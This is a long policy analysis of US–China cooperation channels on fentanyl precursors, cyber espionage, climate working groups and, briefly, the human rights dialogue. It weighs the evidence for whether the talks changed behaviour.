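In November 2026 the White House celebrated the fall in overdose deaths and pointed to its own successes since Trump returned to office. Mann (2026), in *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims about who deserves*, replied that the biggest progress came under Biden. Opioid deaths did fall more sharply under Biden, by 32 percent in 2024, before the tariffs. In 2025 they fell by 19 percent, from an estimated 55,296 to 44,564, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

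The decline has continued more slowly. Jennings (2026) reported in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* that overdose deaths from all drugs fell 12 percent in the year to March 2026, though they rose in 430 counties. Only the last few months of that period came after China's new export controls, so it is too early to judge what the controls achieved.

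The tariffs are more likely than the talks to have changed Chinese policy. China introduced its first controls on precursor exports to North America in the same month that Washington cut the tariff, after introducing none in the previous two years of talks. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

But China also acted when there was no fentanyl tariff. It scheduled three precursors in 2024, before the tariff was imposed, and took further steps after the Supreme Court struck it down. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* found no notable news on fentanyl cooperation from the May 2026 summit, but China put three more precursors under export control that month and added further controls around the September summit. This does not prove that pressure was unnecessary, because Beijing still had other American tariffs to worry about.

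China took many of its steps around the time of a meeting between the two presidents, which suggests that Beijing saves drug measures for occasions when it can get something in return. In 2023 it got the sanctions on the forensic institute lifted, and in 2025 it got a lower tariff. On this view, tariffs and talks worked together, since the tariff gave Washington something to trade and the talks gave both sides a way to agree on the chemicals. Liu (2026) told Congress in June that both approaches had produced some results but neither had created a durable and fully measurable enforcement system.

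Chinese commentators describe the cooperation as help for a country with a drug problem of its own making. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, noted that many of the published joint cases began with American requests. This is largely true, and it makes the cooperation fragile because China would lose much less than the United States by stopping, as it did in 2022.

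### Prosecutions and money laundering

American prosecutors have charged dozens of Chinese citizens and companies over the past decade. A grand jury indicted 22 Chinese nationals and four pharmaceutical companies in September 2025 for trafficking chemicals that dealers use to dilute fentanyl, and prosecutors brought a similar case against six people and two companies in March 2026. The two countries have no extradition treaty, so an American court is unlikely to try a defendant who stays in China, and any conviction in China depends on the Chinese police.

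US–China counternarcotics cooperation has produced a few criminal cases. In August 2026, a Wuhan court sentenced a father and son to prison terms of six years and five and a half years for illegally selling 123 batches of controlled stimulants, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The sentencing came about three years after the DEA passed on the tip in 2023.

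A later investigation went faster. The FBI and the Ministry of Public Security set up a drug working group in January 2026, and in May the Americans sent information about two Chinese suspects. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese police connected this information to a case they already had open and arrested 21 people in mid-August. They also seized precursors that China had not scheduled. The seizure is encouraging because the State Department had complained in 2025 that China often failed to act against companies selling such chemicals. But the precursors were for synthetic cannabinoids, and the Wuhan case concerned stimulants, so neither case shows that China has become quicker to prosecute fentanyl suppliers.

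Money laundering is harder to measure than drug seizures. Mexican cartels earn cash in American cities and need to move it, while many wealthy Chinese want more dollars than the $50,000 a year that their government lets them buy. Underground bankers collect the cartels' dollars, sell them to Chinese customers for yuan paid inside China, and pay the cartels in Mexico, often with the proceeds of exported goods. Little of the money has to cross a border through a bank, so investigators need records from both the United States and China.

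A US–China group on drug intelligence that began in 2002 held only its eleventh meeting in February 2026. China's central bank took part, and the two sides agreed on "concrete next steps" against illicit finance and chemical suppliers, according to the DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People's Republic of China Hold Bilateral* (2026). The agency did not specify the steps or name any laundering case the two countries had solved together.

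## What intrusion monitoring shows about the cyber talks

Hacking is harder to measure than overdose deaths, because a company still has its designs after a hacker copies them and may never notice the theft. Most of the public evidence on whether the cyber talks reduced Chinese hacking therefore comes from private security companies, which detect only some of the intrusions.

The main American complaint was about hacking to steal business secrets for a country's own companies. US officials consider this illegitimate, but they accept that governments spy on each other for national security. When hackers suspected of working for China broke into the Office of Personnel Management, a US government agency, the director of national intelligence remarked that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (Segal 2022), testimony by a specialist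 at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the remark and notes that some close American allies also hack for commercial gain. Chinese officials never seem to have accepted the distinction between spying for national security and spying for commercial gain.

### A working group that met twice

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant blamed one unit of the People's Liberation Army for attacks on 115 companies in the United States. Secretary of State John Kerry announced a cyber working group in April, during a visit to China. Civilian and military officials attended its first meeting, on July 8 in Washington, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013).

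The officials decided to talk more about international rules and to improve coordination between the two countries' computer emergency response teams. They also agreed to meet again by the end of the year, the U.S. State Department reported. They met in the first week of December, but Segal, in *Chinese Predictions for Cyberspace in 2014*, found no public report of what they discussed or whether they made progress.

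The Americans were in an awkward position by then. Edward Snowden, a former US government contractor, had told a Hong Kong newspaper that the National Security Agency was responsible for over 61,000 hacking operations worldwide, many of them aimed at Hong Kong and mainland China (BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*). In 2014 the Pentagon tried to show restraint by briefing Chinese officers on its doctrine for offensive cyber operations, but the Chinese did not brief the Americans in return. The Chinese officers who came to such talks worked in the army's foreign affairs office, so they did not run the hacking.

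On May 19, 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. China suspended the working group in response. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied that the Chinese military had ever stolen trade secrets, called China a victim of American hacking and accused Washington of a "lack of sincerity". James Lewis, a former US official, had told Congress in July 2013 that Chinese officials no longer denied the thefts in private.

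The US said in June that it was ready to resume the talks, according to PBS's *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014). Kerry went to Beijing in July but left without an agreement to resume them (FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry’s Beijing trip* (2014)), and the working group never met again.

Unlike the suspension that followed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, this one was a response to an American action on the channel's own subject. The Justice Department had little prospect of trying officers who stayed in China. But the United States lost only a channel that had met twice and had no public results, so even a small deterrent effect could have made the indictment worthwhile.

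### The promise of September 2015

In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profit from hacking. By late summer, just before Xi's first state visit to the United States, newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. On September 16, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

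Obama and Xi announced the result on September 25. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) records that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The promise covered only theft with a commercial purpose. It left both governments free to spy on each other's officials and armed forces, and even to steal a company's secrets for military use. It included no way to check compliance and no penalty for violations. Its terms were the same for both sides, but they required little change from the United States, which says it does not steal secrets for American companies.

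The presidents also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and to set up a group of senior experts on international rules. A new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime would review how well each side was responding to requests, with a hotline for urgent problems. The dialogue was to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that.

The standing channel had been closed for 16 months when the two governments made this deal. A threat of sanctions and an approaching summit led to the agreement, which then created a new channel.

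### Three rounds on cybercrime

The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, and Guo Shengkun, head of China's Ministry of Public Security, led the Chinese side. His delegation to the first round included the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). This was an improvement on meeting the army's foreign affairs office, since the Ministry of State Security had hackers of its own.

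The governments met most of their deadlines. The table draws on the summary of the first round and on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) and *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

| Promise | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First three rounds | End of 2015, June 2016, end of 2016 | All held on time |
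| Joint exercise with imaginary incidents | Spring 2016 | Held in April 2016 |
| Rules for using the hotline | Before the second round | Agreed by June 2016 |
| Seminar on protecting networks | August 2016 | Held that month |
| Test of the hotline | Before September 2016 | Hotline launched by December; no public report of the test |
| Seminar on terrorists' use of technology | Before the third round | Held in November 2016 |
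| Second joint exercise | Before the third round | No mention in the December summary |

These are good results by the standards of the trade commission, but the table lists only outputs. The two sides compiled status reports on their joint cases, yet none of the three public summaries gives the number of requests for help, the share answered or the number of hotline calls. The group of senior experts met only once, in May 2016.

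When Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson pulled out of the second round because of a mass shooting in Orlando, China still sent senior leaders, which an American official took as a good sign (NDTV). At the third round, the two sides recommended meeting once a year instead of twice. The next day, national security adviser Susan Rice met Guo to stress "the importance of fully adhering" to the 2015 promises (Price 2016, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price*). In 2017, the Trump administration merged the dialogue into a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity.

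### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence on the promise itself is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye reviewed 72 hacking groups that it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests, covering early 2013 to mid-2016. It counted a compromise whenever a group got into a victim's network from outside. The data came from its investigations of break-ins, the client networks it monitored and the sensors in its products.

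FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 on the networks of American organizations and 80 in 25 other countries. The number active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye is fairly credible here because it sells protection against hackers and has no obvious reason to report that the most famous ones are becoming less active.

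Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that private security executives and government advisers also thought China was keeping its promise. Their opinions are weaker evidence than a second count of intrusions would be. But a senior Obama administration official said the administration was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant.

FireEye's figures are least reliable for the months after the agreement, because victims often discover long intrusions late. Over 40 months, 262 compromises average fewer than seven new ones a month, so a monthly count of 70 must include long intrusions in every month they lasted. The blog emptywheel pointed out that the recent numbers might rise as companies called in FireEye to investigate hacks that had started months or years before.

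Suppose that hackers enter ten new networks on the first day of every month, stay in each for six months, and get caught on the last day of each stay. At any time they are inside 60 networks. An investigator who graphs the known intrusions at the end of May will count all 60 that were active in December, 50 of those active in January, and only ten of those active in May. The graph falls by 83 percent in five months, although the hackers have not changed anything.

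The real distortion was probably smaller, since FireEye's sensors could catch some break-ins at once. Late discovery also cannot easily explain a decline that began two years before the study. But late discovery does make the very low figures for early 2016 less reliable than those from earlier in the decline.

FireEye could also see intrusions only where it had customers or investigations. In June 2015 it had 3,100 customers in 67 countries (Weedon 2015, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). The sample was large but not random, and FireEye would have missed hackers who moved on to smaller, unprotected companies.

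An even bigger problem is that the 2015 promise depends on why hackers steal something, while monitoring mostly shows where they have been. In early 2016, FireEye saw one group collecting files on navigational software at an American technology company. The theft would break the promise if a Chinese manufacturer was going to copy and sell the software with the government's knowledge, but not if the Chinese air force wanted it for its missiles. FireEye acknowledged this "gray area" and said it could not settle such cases without seeing how the data were used.

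The study does not cover American hacking, so it cannot show whether the United States kept its side of the agreement. There is no comparable public count of intrusions into Chinese networks.

### Why the number of break-ins fell

The agreement did not start the decline, which FireEye dates to the middle of 2014, more than a year earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi describes his campaign against corrupt officials |
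| February 2013 | Mandiant publishes its report on the Chinese army unit |
| April 2014 | FireEye's count stands above 70 |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five officers; China suspends the working group |
| Mid-2014 | The decline begins |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce their agreement |
| December 2015 | China reorganizes its armed forces and creates a new cyber branch |
| May 2016 | FireEye's count is below five |

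The indictment best matches the start of the decline in timing. It was the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with hacking for commercial gain, and break-ins began to fall within weeks or months. But this is a single coincidence, and Xi was also tightening his control over the army and internet policy in 2014.

China's military reforms are a good explanation for a gradual decline. Xi wanted to stop officials and officers from using state resources for their own purposes, which would have included hacking companies on the side. He also wanted the army's hackers to concentrate on preparing for war. The formal reorganization came too late to have started the decline, though army units may have changed their behavior before it.

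The third explanation is that Chinese hackers got better at hiding. Segal suggests that Beijing may already have planned to move commercial espionage from the army to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and may have used the agreement to get diplomatic credit for a temporary lull. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) reports that by 2022 the ministry was conducting most of China's cyber espionage worldwide, often by exploiting software flaws or breaking in through a third party.

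A count of compromises can be almost meaningless when hackers break in through a third party. In a campaign known as Cloud Hopper, hackers targeted companies that run computer systems for many clients. One such break-in can expose dozens of businesses, so the number of break-ins can fall while the amount of stolen data rises.

FireEye saw no coordinated change in how the groups operated, and one used the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. This is only modest evidence against the third explanation, because FireEye could no longer study any groups that had learned to hide. Stronger evidence comes from a group that apparently stopped attacking organizations in the United States but kept attacking others in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye could still see this group, so it had changed its targets, at least for a time.

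At least part of the decline was therefore probably real. American pressure and Chinese reforms most likely started it, and the agreement may have deepened or prolonged it. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and was then at FireEye, gave some of the credit to the threat of sanctions. Meetings of the working group can't have helped start the decline, because China had suspended them.

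### The return of commercial theft

According to Segal, it was clear by 2018 that Chinese groups were again stealing from American companies. Their targets included aerospace, semiconductors and information technology, which Beijing considers important for China's economic future. That December, the Justice Department indicted two Chinese men over the Cloud Hopper hacking campaign, alleging that they had worked with a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. Thirteen other countries also blamed China or expressed concern.

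Indictments are a poor measure of how much hacking occurs. Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, often years after the theft, and the defendants rarely appear in court to challenge the evidence. A rise in indictments may only reflect more effort by the Justice Department. But indictments include details that a count of break-ins lacks, such as who the hackers worked for.

Segal offers two explanations for the return of commercial espionage. Beijing may never have meant to give it up, or it may have decided that the promise was no longer worth keeping once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. In July 2021 US prosecutors charged four hackers from the Ministry of State Security over a campaign that allegedly ran from 2011 to 2018. If the charges are right and the campaign was partly commercial, at least some of the ministry's hackers ignored the agreement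 from the start. That would favor the first explanation, though other groups may have stopped and then resumed.

Even on a generous reading, the promise held for only two or three years. A pause that long could still have saved American companies a lot of money, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much they would have lost without it.

### Intrusions into infrastructure and telephone networks

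American concern later shifted to hackers who break into essential services so they can disrupt those services in a war. The best-known group is Volt Typhoon, which the United States links to the Chinese government. Another group, Salt Typhoon, has broken into telecommunications companies, and Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) describes the group's links to China's Ministry of State Security.

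The 2015 promise does not cover these intrusions, because their purpose is not commercial advantage. That year China also accepted a UN norm against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and the two presidents welcomed the UN report that contained it. But a hacker who gains access to a water utility and waits has not yet damaged anything, so China could argue that it has followed this norm too.

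The two governments discussed the intrusions in a closed half-day meeting that became public in 2025. American officials raised break-ins at ports, airports, water utilities, telephone networks and the Treasury. SOFX reports that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, did not directly admit responsibility but pointed to American support for Taiwan as a reason for the attacks. This remark did not bring the Americans closer to stopping the intrusions, but if the account is accurate, they learned more about China's motives from it than from any published summary of the cybercrime dialogue.

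The two countries have continued to accuse each other publicly. In March 2025 the United States took action against 12 Chinese nationals, including two law enforcement officers, over hacking, and in April China announced that it was pursuing three alleged American operatives over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games (Bodeen (2025)). That September a congressional committee alleged that Chinese-backed hackers had conducted an espionage campaign during the tariff talks. China's embassy accused the committee of smearing China, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The talks went on anyway, and the two presidents reached a deal that autumn.

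Washington has relied more on disrupting the hackers than on persuading Beijing. In August 2026 it seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used to break into the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate (KSL's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*). It had carried out similar operations in 2024 and 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. These operations have not stopped the hacking either. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes new research on a three-year hacking operation against government, defense and infrastructure networks.

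Segal told Congress in 2022 that diplomacy would continue to have little effect on Chinese hacking, but he still wanted direct talks on how each side plans and conducts cyber operations. Even if talks fail to stop espionage, they could help each government avoid mistaking it for the start of an attack.

Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Americans wanted to discuss cooperation with China on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. The closest precedent is from December 2016, when the two governments planned, at the last round of their cybercrime dialogue, to exchange malware samples regularly and tell each other whether the samples were useful. Neither government has published an assessment of whether those exchanges worked.

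## What projects and policies came out of the climate working groups

The climate talks, unlike the cyber talks, produced regular public progress reports, and a few promises from their joint statements later became law. It is harder to tell whether the talks caused those laws, because China had other reasons for much of what it did.

The two governments founded the Climate Change Working Group in April 2013, during John Kerry's first visit to China as secretary of state. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, led it with Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's main economic planning agency. They planned to meet at least twice a year and report annually to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue.

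In its first report, the U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2013) proposed five initiatives, on vehicles, smart grids, carbon capture, emissions data, and energy efficiency in buildings and industry. A smart grid is an electricity network that constantly monitors and adjusts supply and demand. Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide from a power station or factory to use it or store it underground.

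The group promised detailed plans for all five by October 2013, but the governments did not agree on them until February 2014. The plans did name the agencies leading each task and set deadlines, according to *U.S. and China Agree on Concrete Action Steps*, by the American environmental organization NRDC.

### The five initiatives by 2016

The table compares the plans in the group's first report and in U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2014) with the results in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-China Strategic & Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2016).

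| Initiative | Plan | Position in mid-2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | New US truck standards by the end of 2016; China's sixth set of emission limits by about the end of 2017 | China due to release its draft limits that summer; US truck standards nearly final |
| Smart grids | Four demonstration projects | Results from Irvine, California, and Tianjin; a draft study estimating benefits at three to seven times the cost |
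| Carbon capture | Several complete projects in both countries | Six pairs of projects; one plan to store a million tonnes a year, and one engineering design in progress |
| Emissions data | American help with reporting systems for ten Chinese industries | Workshops, and a trial in the oil and gas industry |
| Buildings and industry | Pilot projects in which contractors earn their fee from the energy they save | Three pilots, with expected savings of 25 to 51 percent |

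The vehicle standards mattered most, because they apply to every manufacturer, while a pilot project changes a few buildings. The United States finished its truck standards in August 2016. China issued its new limits for cars that December, a year early, and for heavy trucks in June 2018, about six months late. American agencies had run study tours and workshops for Chinese officials on how to set and enforce such rules. But China had been tightening its limits in stages since about 2000, mostly following European standards, so it would probably have adopted a sixth set without the exchanges, which more likely affected timing and enforcement.

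Carbon capture made the least progress. Summit Power, the American partner in one of the first four pairs, never built its plant in Texas. In 2023 the two governments were still aiming for at least five large projects in each country by 2030.

GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), which provides a check on the group's own account, reports that the State Department had spent or committed $5.8 million on the group's clean energy work through September 2015. The department had set numerical targets for some individual initiatives, but not for the group as a whole. By that month, the initiatives had trained 48 people, against a target of 900, and attracted $11,000 of investment, against a target of $1.65 million. They had started slowly, but most of the deadlines were still a year or more away, so it was too early to call them failures.

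The initiatives had adopted measures projected to avoid 14 million tonnes of carbon dioxide through 2030, which is about what China emits in half a day. The target was about 200,000 tonnes, and exceeding it by a factor of 70 mostly shows that it was a poor forecast.

State Department officials told GAO that they had no targets for the whole group because negotiating them with China would be difficult. They later agreed to set some for their own use, and had done so by April 2017, according to GAO. By then the group had held its last round. Another was due in China in early 2017, but the Trump administration let the group lapse.

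The group's separate policy dialogue may have done more than its projects. In the year to July 2014 the two sides met four times to discuss the next global climate agreement and agreed to share their plans for limiting emissions after 2020. That November, Obama and Xi jointly announced new emissions targets. Officials at the Energy and State Departments told GAO that trust from the joint work had helped bring about both the announcement and the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target.

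In *S&ED Opening Session Remarks* (Kerry and Lew, 2016), Kerry contrasted this success with the 2009 Copenhagen summit, where the two countries took opposite sides and the negotiation "literally crashed". These officials were judging their own work, but their account is plausible because the working group had already been discussing the subject of the presidents' announcement.

The two governments produced less than their lists of results suggest. More than 50 of the 120 results of the 2016 Strategic and Economic Dialogue concerned climate, energy or the environment, but most of the 120 appeared to repeat earlier agreements, according to China-US Focus' *Climate Change Outcomes of the 2016 Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2016).

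### The Clean Energy Research Center

The best-documented joint project, the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center, was older than the working group. Obama and Hu announced the $150 million center in November 2009, and each government would pay its own scientists to work on shared projects. GAO found that the US Department of Energy had committed $47.5 million by September 2015, and that private partners roughly doubled the American spending. From 2011 to 2015 the center ran more than 80 projects on cleaner coal, cleaner vehicles and energy-efficient buildings.

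By the end of 2015 the center had reported 44 significant research results, 26 patent applications and 15 new products, including a sealant that stops air and moisture from leaking through walls. Researchers also used data from a Chinese power station to model carbon capture at an American one, and found that capture could cost much less than they had first estimated. In the vehicle program, the two sides shared battery test data, which saved them months of testing.

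These results would have been hard to get without a partner in the other country. But the figure of 44 is not enough to judge whether the center did well, because the center had set no targets for any of its main measures. Energy Department officials argued that nobody can know in advance what research will produce. GAO replied that research programs should still set targets under White House guidance.

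The department had set targets by February 2020, in the final year of the center's second and last phase. That phase ran from 2016 to 2020, according to the World Resources Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*.

In 2014 a commission that advises Congress on China raised concerns about Chinese theft of American technology through such projects. The center's main protection was a technology management plan, which everyone in a research program had to accept before work could begin. The plan set out who would own new inventions and required participants to negotiate in good faith over nonexclusive licenses, which leave the owner free to license the same invention to others.

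At least one American company used the plan to settle a dispute with its Chinese partner, which wanted exclusive rights to a technology the company wanted to sell to several Chinese firms. The American company got the terms it wanted. Eight of the 12 participating organizations that discussed the subject with GAO called the plan helpful, and none reported serious problems with how the department managed the risk.

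The plan did much less to persuade companies to share technology they already owned. American participants shared such technology with Chinese organizations in only three of the 80-odd projects. Three of the seven companies GAO asked had concerns about China, for example that its courts would not reliably protect them. The lack of complaints is only modest evidence that the plan worked, because companies that don't share their best technology have little to lose.

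The US Trade and Development Agency ran a smaller program that paid for studies and trade visits to help US companies sell clean energy equipment in China. The program's 24 projects had generated about $230 million in exports by September 2015, but a single study accounted for almost $135 million of that. The agency stopped working in China from fiscal year 2019.

### Hydrofluorocarbons, from a summit to a treaty

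Manufacturers use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in refrigerators and air conditioners in place of gases that destroy the ozone layer. But many HFCs trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

Governments disagreed about which treaty should cover HFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had a good record of eliminating ozone-destroying chemicals and a fund to help poorer countries pay. China had resisted using it for HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer, and preferred the UN climate treaty.

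On June 8, 2013, Obama and Xi agreed on a compromise. Countries would use the "expertise and institutions" of the Montreal Protocol to cut the production and use of HFCs, but would continue to count and report HFC emissions under the climate treaty. The working group handled the follow-up, and American and Chinese negotiators met separately to prepare for the global talks. In the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (September 2016), both governments committed to reaching an agreement by the end of the year.

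They met that deadline in October 2016, when nearly 200 countries adopted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol in Kigali, Rwanda. It requires the United States to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. China had to stop increasing them in 2024 and must cut them by 80 percent by 2045.

China ratified the amendment in June 2021. The first Trump administration never sent it to the Senate, but in December 2020 Trump signed a law that ordered the same 85 percent cut, with strong support from American manufacturers. The Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022. China had suspended climate talks about six weeks earlier, but by then neither country needed them to continue its cuts.

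The 2013 compromise on HFCs is the strongest example in favor of the climate talks. Many countries already wanted an HFC amendment, so Obama and Xi did not come up with the idea. But China makes more HFCs than any other country, and an amendment without it would have achieved much less. The compromise dealt with the specific objection that had kept China from agreeing.

Compliance is less certain. In 2016 China said that it would keep controlling HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making another refrigerant. Atmospheric measurements put global HFC-23 emissions at a record high in 2018, even though the cuts that China and India had reported should have nearly eliminated them. This global figure does not show which country was responsible, but it is a reason not to rely on reported cuts alone.

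### A second group that took two years to start

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. Kerry, by then President Biden's climate envoy, resumed talks with Xie, and that November they issued the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021). They planned to set up a new working group that would "meet regularly" and to hold a meeting on methane in the first half of 2022.

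Methane is the main component of natural gas, and it also escapes from coal mines, landfills and cattle. It traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but stays in the air for only about a decade, so cutting it slows warming quickly. China said it intended to write a national methane plan before the UN climate conference of November 2022. According to Dialogue Earth's *China and the US give surprise declaration on climate cooperation*, China had stayed out of the Global Methane Pledge, which other countries had launched the week before China's statement.

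The declaration contained no new commitments on coal, according to *The US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on enhancing climate action in the 2020s*, a response from the climate think tank E3G. A commentator quoted by Dialogue Earth thought the declaration merely reflected the two countries' current policies.

The new group had not met when China suspended climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. China was responsible for the delay after that, but both governments had let the first nine months pass without a meeting.

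The group got under way after Kerry and Xie decided to "operationalize" it in the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023), two years after they had announced it. They also agreed to restart an energy efficiency forum that had supported the first working group.

John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin replaced Kerry and Xie and led two rounds in 2024, in Washington in May and in Beijing in September. By the second round the group had four subgroups, on energy, methane, the reuse of materials, and cooperation between states and provinces. But its published results were mostly exchanges and plans for more exchanges. In the May *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*, the two sides said they would intensify discussions of how each could reach its own existing goals. The first working group had at least announced four pairs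 of carbon capture projects within 15 months.

### Two promises from Sunnylands

At Sunnylands, both governments promised that their 2035 climate targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. This was a change for China, whose main earlier targets covered only carbon dioxide.

Both governments kept their promises on coverage. In December 2024 the Biden administration set a target of cutting emissions by 61 to 66 percent from their 2005 level. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7 to 10 percent from their peak, its first target for an absolute reduction.

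Kerry and Xie had also promised that the targets would be in line with keeping global warming well below 2 degrees Celsius. China's target is hard to reconcile with that goal. Xi also didn't specify how high the peak would be, so nobody can calculate exactly how much China may emit in 2035. The American target was much more ambitious, but Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement a month later.

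China kept its promise on coverage after the United States had abandoned its own target, so the promise was more than a favor to Washington. The UN conference of December 2023 had also asked every country for the same kind of target. But Kerry and Xie had agreed a month earlier to back that request, and support from the world's two largest emitters probably made it easier to adopt. The talks may therefore have influenced China's target both directly and through the UN.

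China released its methane plan on November 7, 2023, a year late and on the last day of the Sunnylands talks. The timing suggests that the talks served as a deadline, as the annual rounds of the older forums had. The plan set no target for total methane emissions, but China later tightened its rules for coal mines. From April 2025, new mines could no longer release drained gas containing at least 8 percent methane, except in small flows. The old threshold was 30 percent.

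The United States issued a rule in December 2023 that made oil and gas companies find and repair methane leaks. American regulators had been working on it since 2021, so the talks with China probably contributed little. In 2025 Congress postponed a separate fee on methane until 2034, and the Environmental Protection Agency gave companies more time to comply with the leak rule.

### Why China acted

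China had strong domestic reasons for many of these policies. Coal smoke and diesel exhaust cause smog as well as global warming, and the working group's first report listed cleaner air, better public health and energy security among the benefits of cooperation. In 2015, Vice Premier Wang Yang said the core of China's climate action, from an economic perspective, was to "shift its growth model", according to Amy He's *Kerry praises US-China on climate efforts* (2015). American and Chinese energy experts made a similar point in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2016 Energy Track II Consensus Document* (2016), calling the reorganization of both economies the biggest single driver of the move to clean energy.

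The joint projects can hardly have affected how much wind and solar power China built. American agencies committed $97 million to clean energy cooperation with China over eight years, less than a thousandth of the about $103 billion that China invested in renewable energy in 2015 alone. China was also investing because it wanted to lead the world in making solar panels, batteries and electric cars.

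Domestic interests explain the HFC agreement less well. HFCs do not cause smog, and replacing them costs manufacturers money. Smog also does not explain why China included all greenhouse gases in its 2035 target. The talks probably had more effect on these diplomatic choices than on China's investment in clean energy, which would have been profitable anyway.

### What survived 2025

The Trump administration let the second working group lapse after its September 2024 round, much as it had let the first lapse in 2017. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026, and Trump ordered the country out of the underlying UN climate treaty the same month.

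The HFC cuts survived much better. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed relaxing some of its related rules in 2025, but the law Trump signed in his first term still required the 85 percent cut. Both parties and the regulated companies had supported the law. Biden's 2035 target lacked both kinds of support, and a president could abandon it without Congress.

CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* described cooperation below the national level as fruitful, especially between California and China. An analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *China, US Further Cooperation on Climate Crisis* predicted in 2023 that American states could continue to work with China after a change of government in Washington. States can share rules and technology with China, but they cannot set a national emissions target.

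American failures on climate were mostly reversals, while China was more often late. In September 2016, for example, both governments promised to publish strategies for cutting emissions by the middle of the century. The Obama administration published its strategy that November, and the next administration dropped it. China did not publish its own until October 2021. China also said in 2016 that it would start a national carbon market the following year. It announced the market in December 2017, but trading did not begin until July 2021.

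Delays matter because emissions keep accumulating, and China's biggest shortfall may be yet to come. In Glasgow it promised to reduce its coal use between 2026 and 2030. That promise did not yet apply in 2024, but that year China began building more coal-fired power capacity than in any year since 2015.

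## What participants and prisoner cases show about the human rights dialogue

Outsiders could check many climate promises against laws and published targets, but the human rights dialogue left almost no joint texts. Most of the evidence about it therefore comes from participants and close observers, and from what happened to prisoners whose names the Americans raised.

China began human rights talks with Western governments after the killings around Tiananmen Square. It wanted to head off American trade sanctions and avoid censure at the UN Human Rights Commission, according to Dui Hua's *Means of Engagement*. The Dui Hua Foundation is a San Francisco group that asks Chinese officials about political prisoners. Its founder, the businessman John Kamm, began asking about them in 1990.

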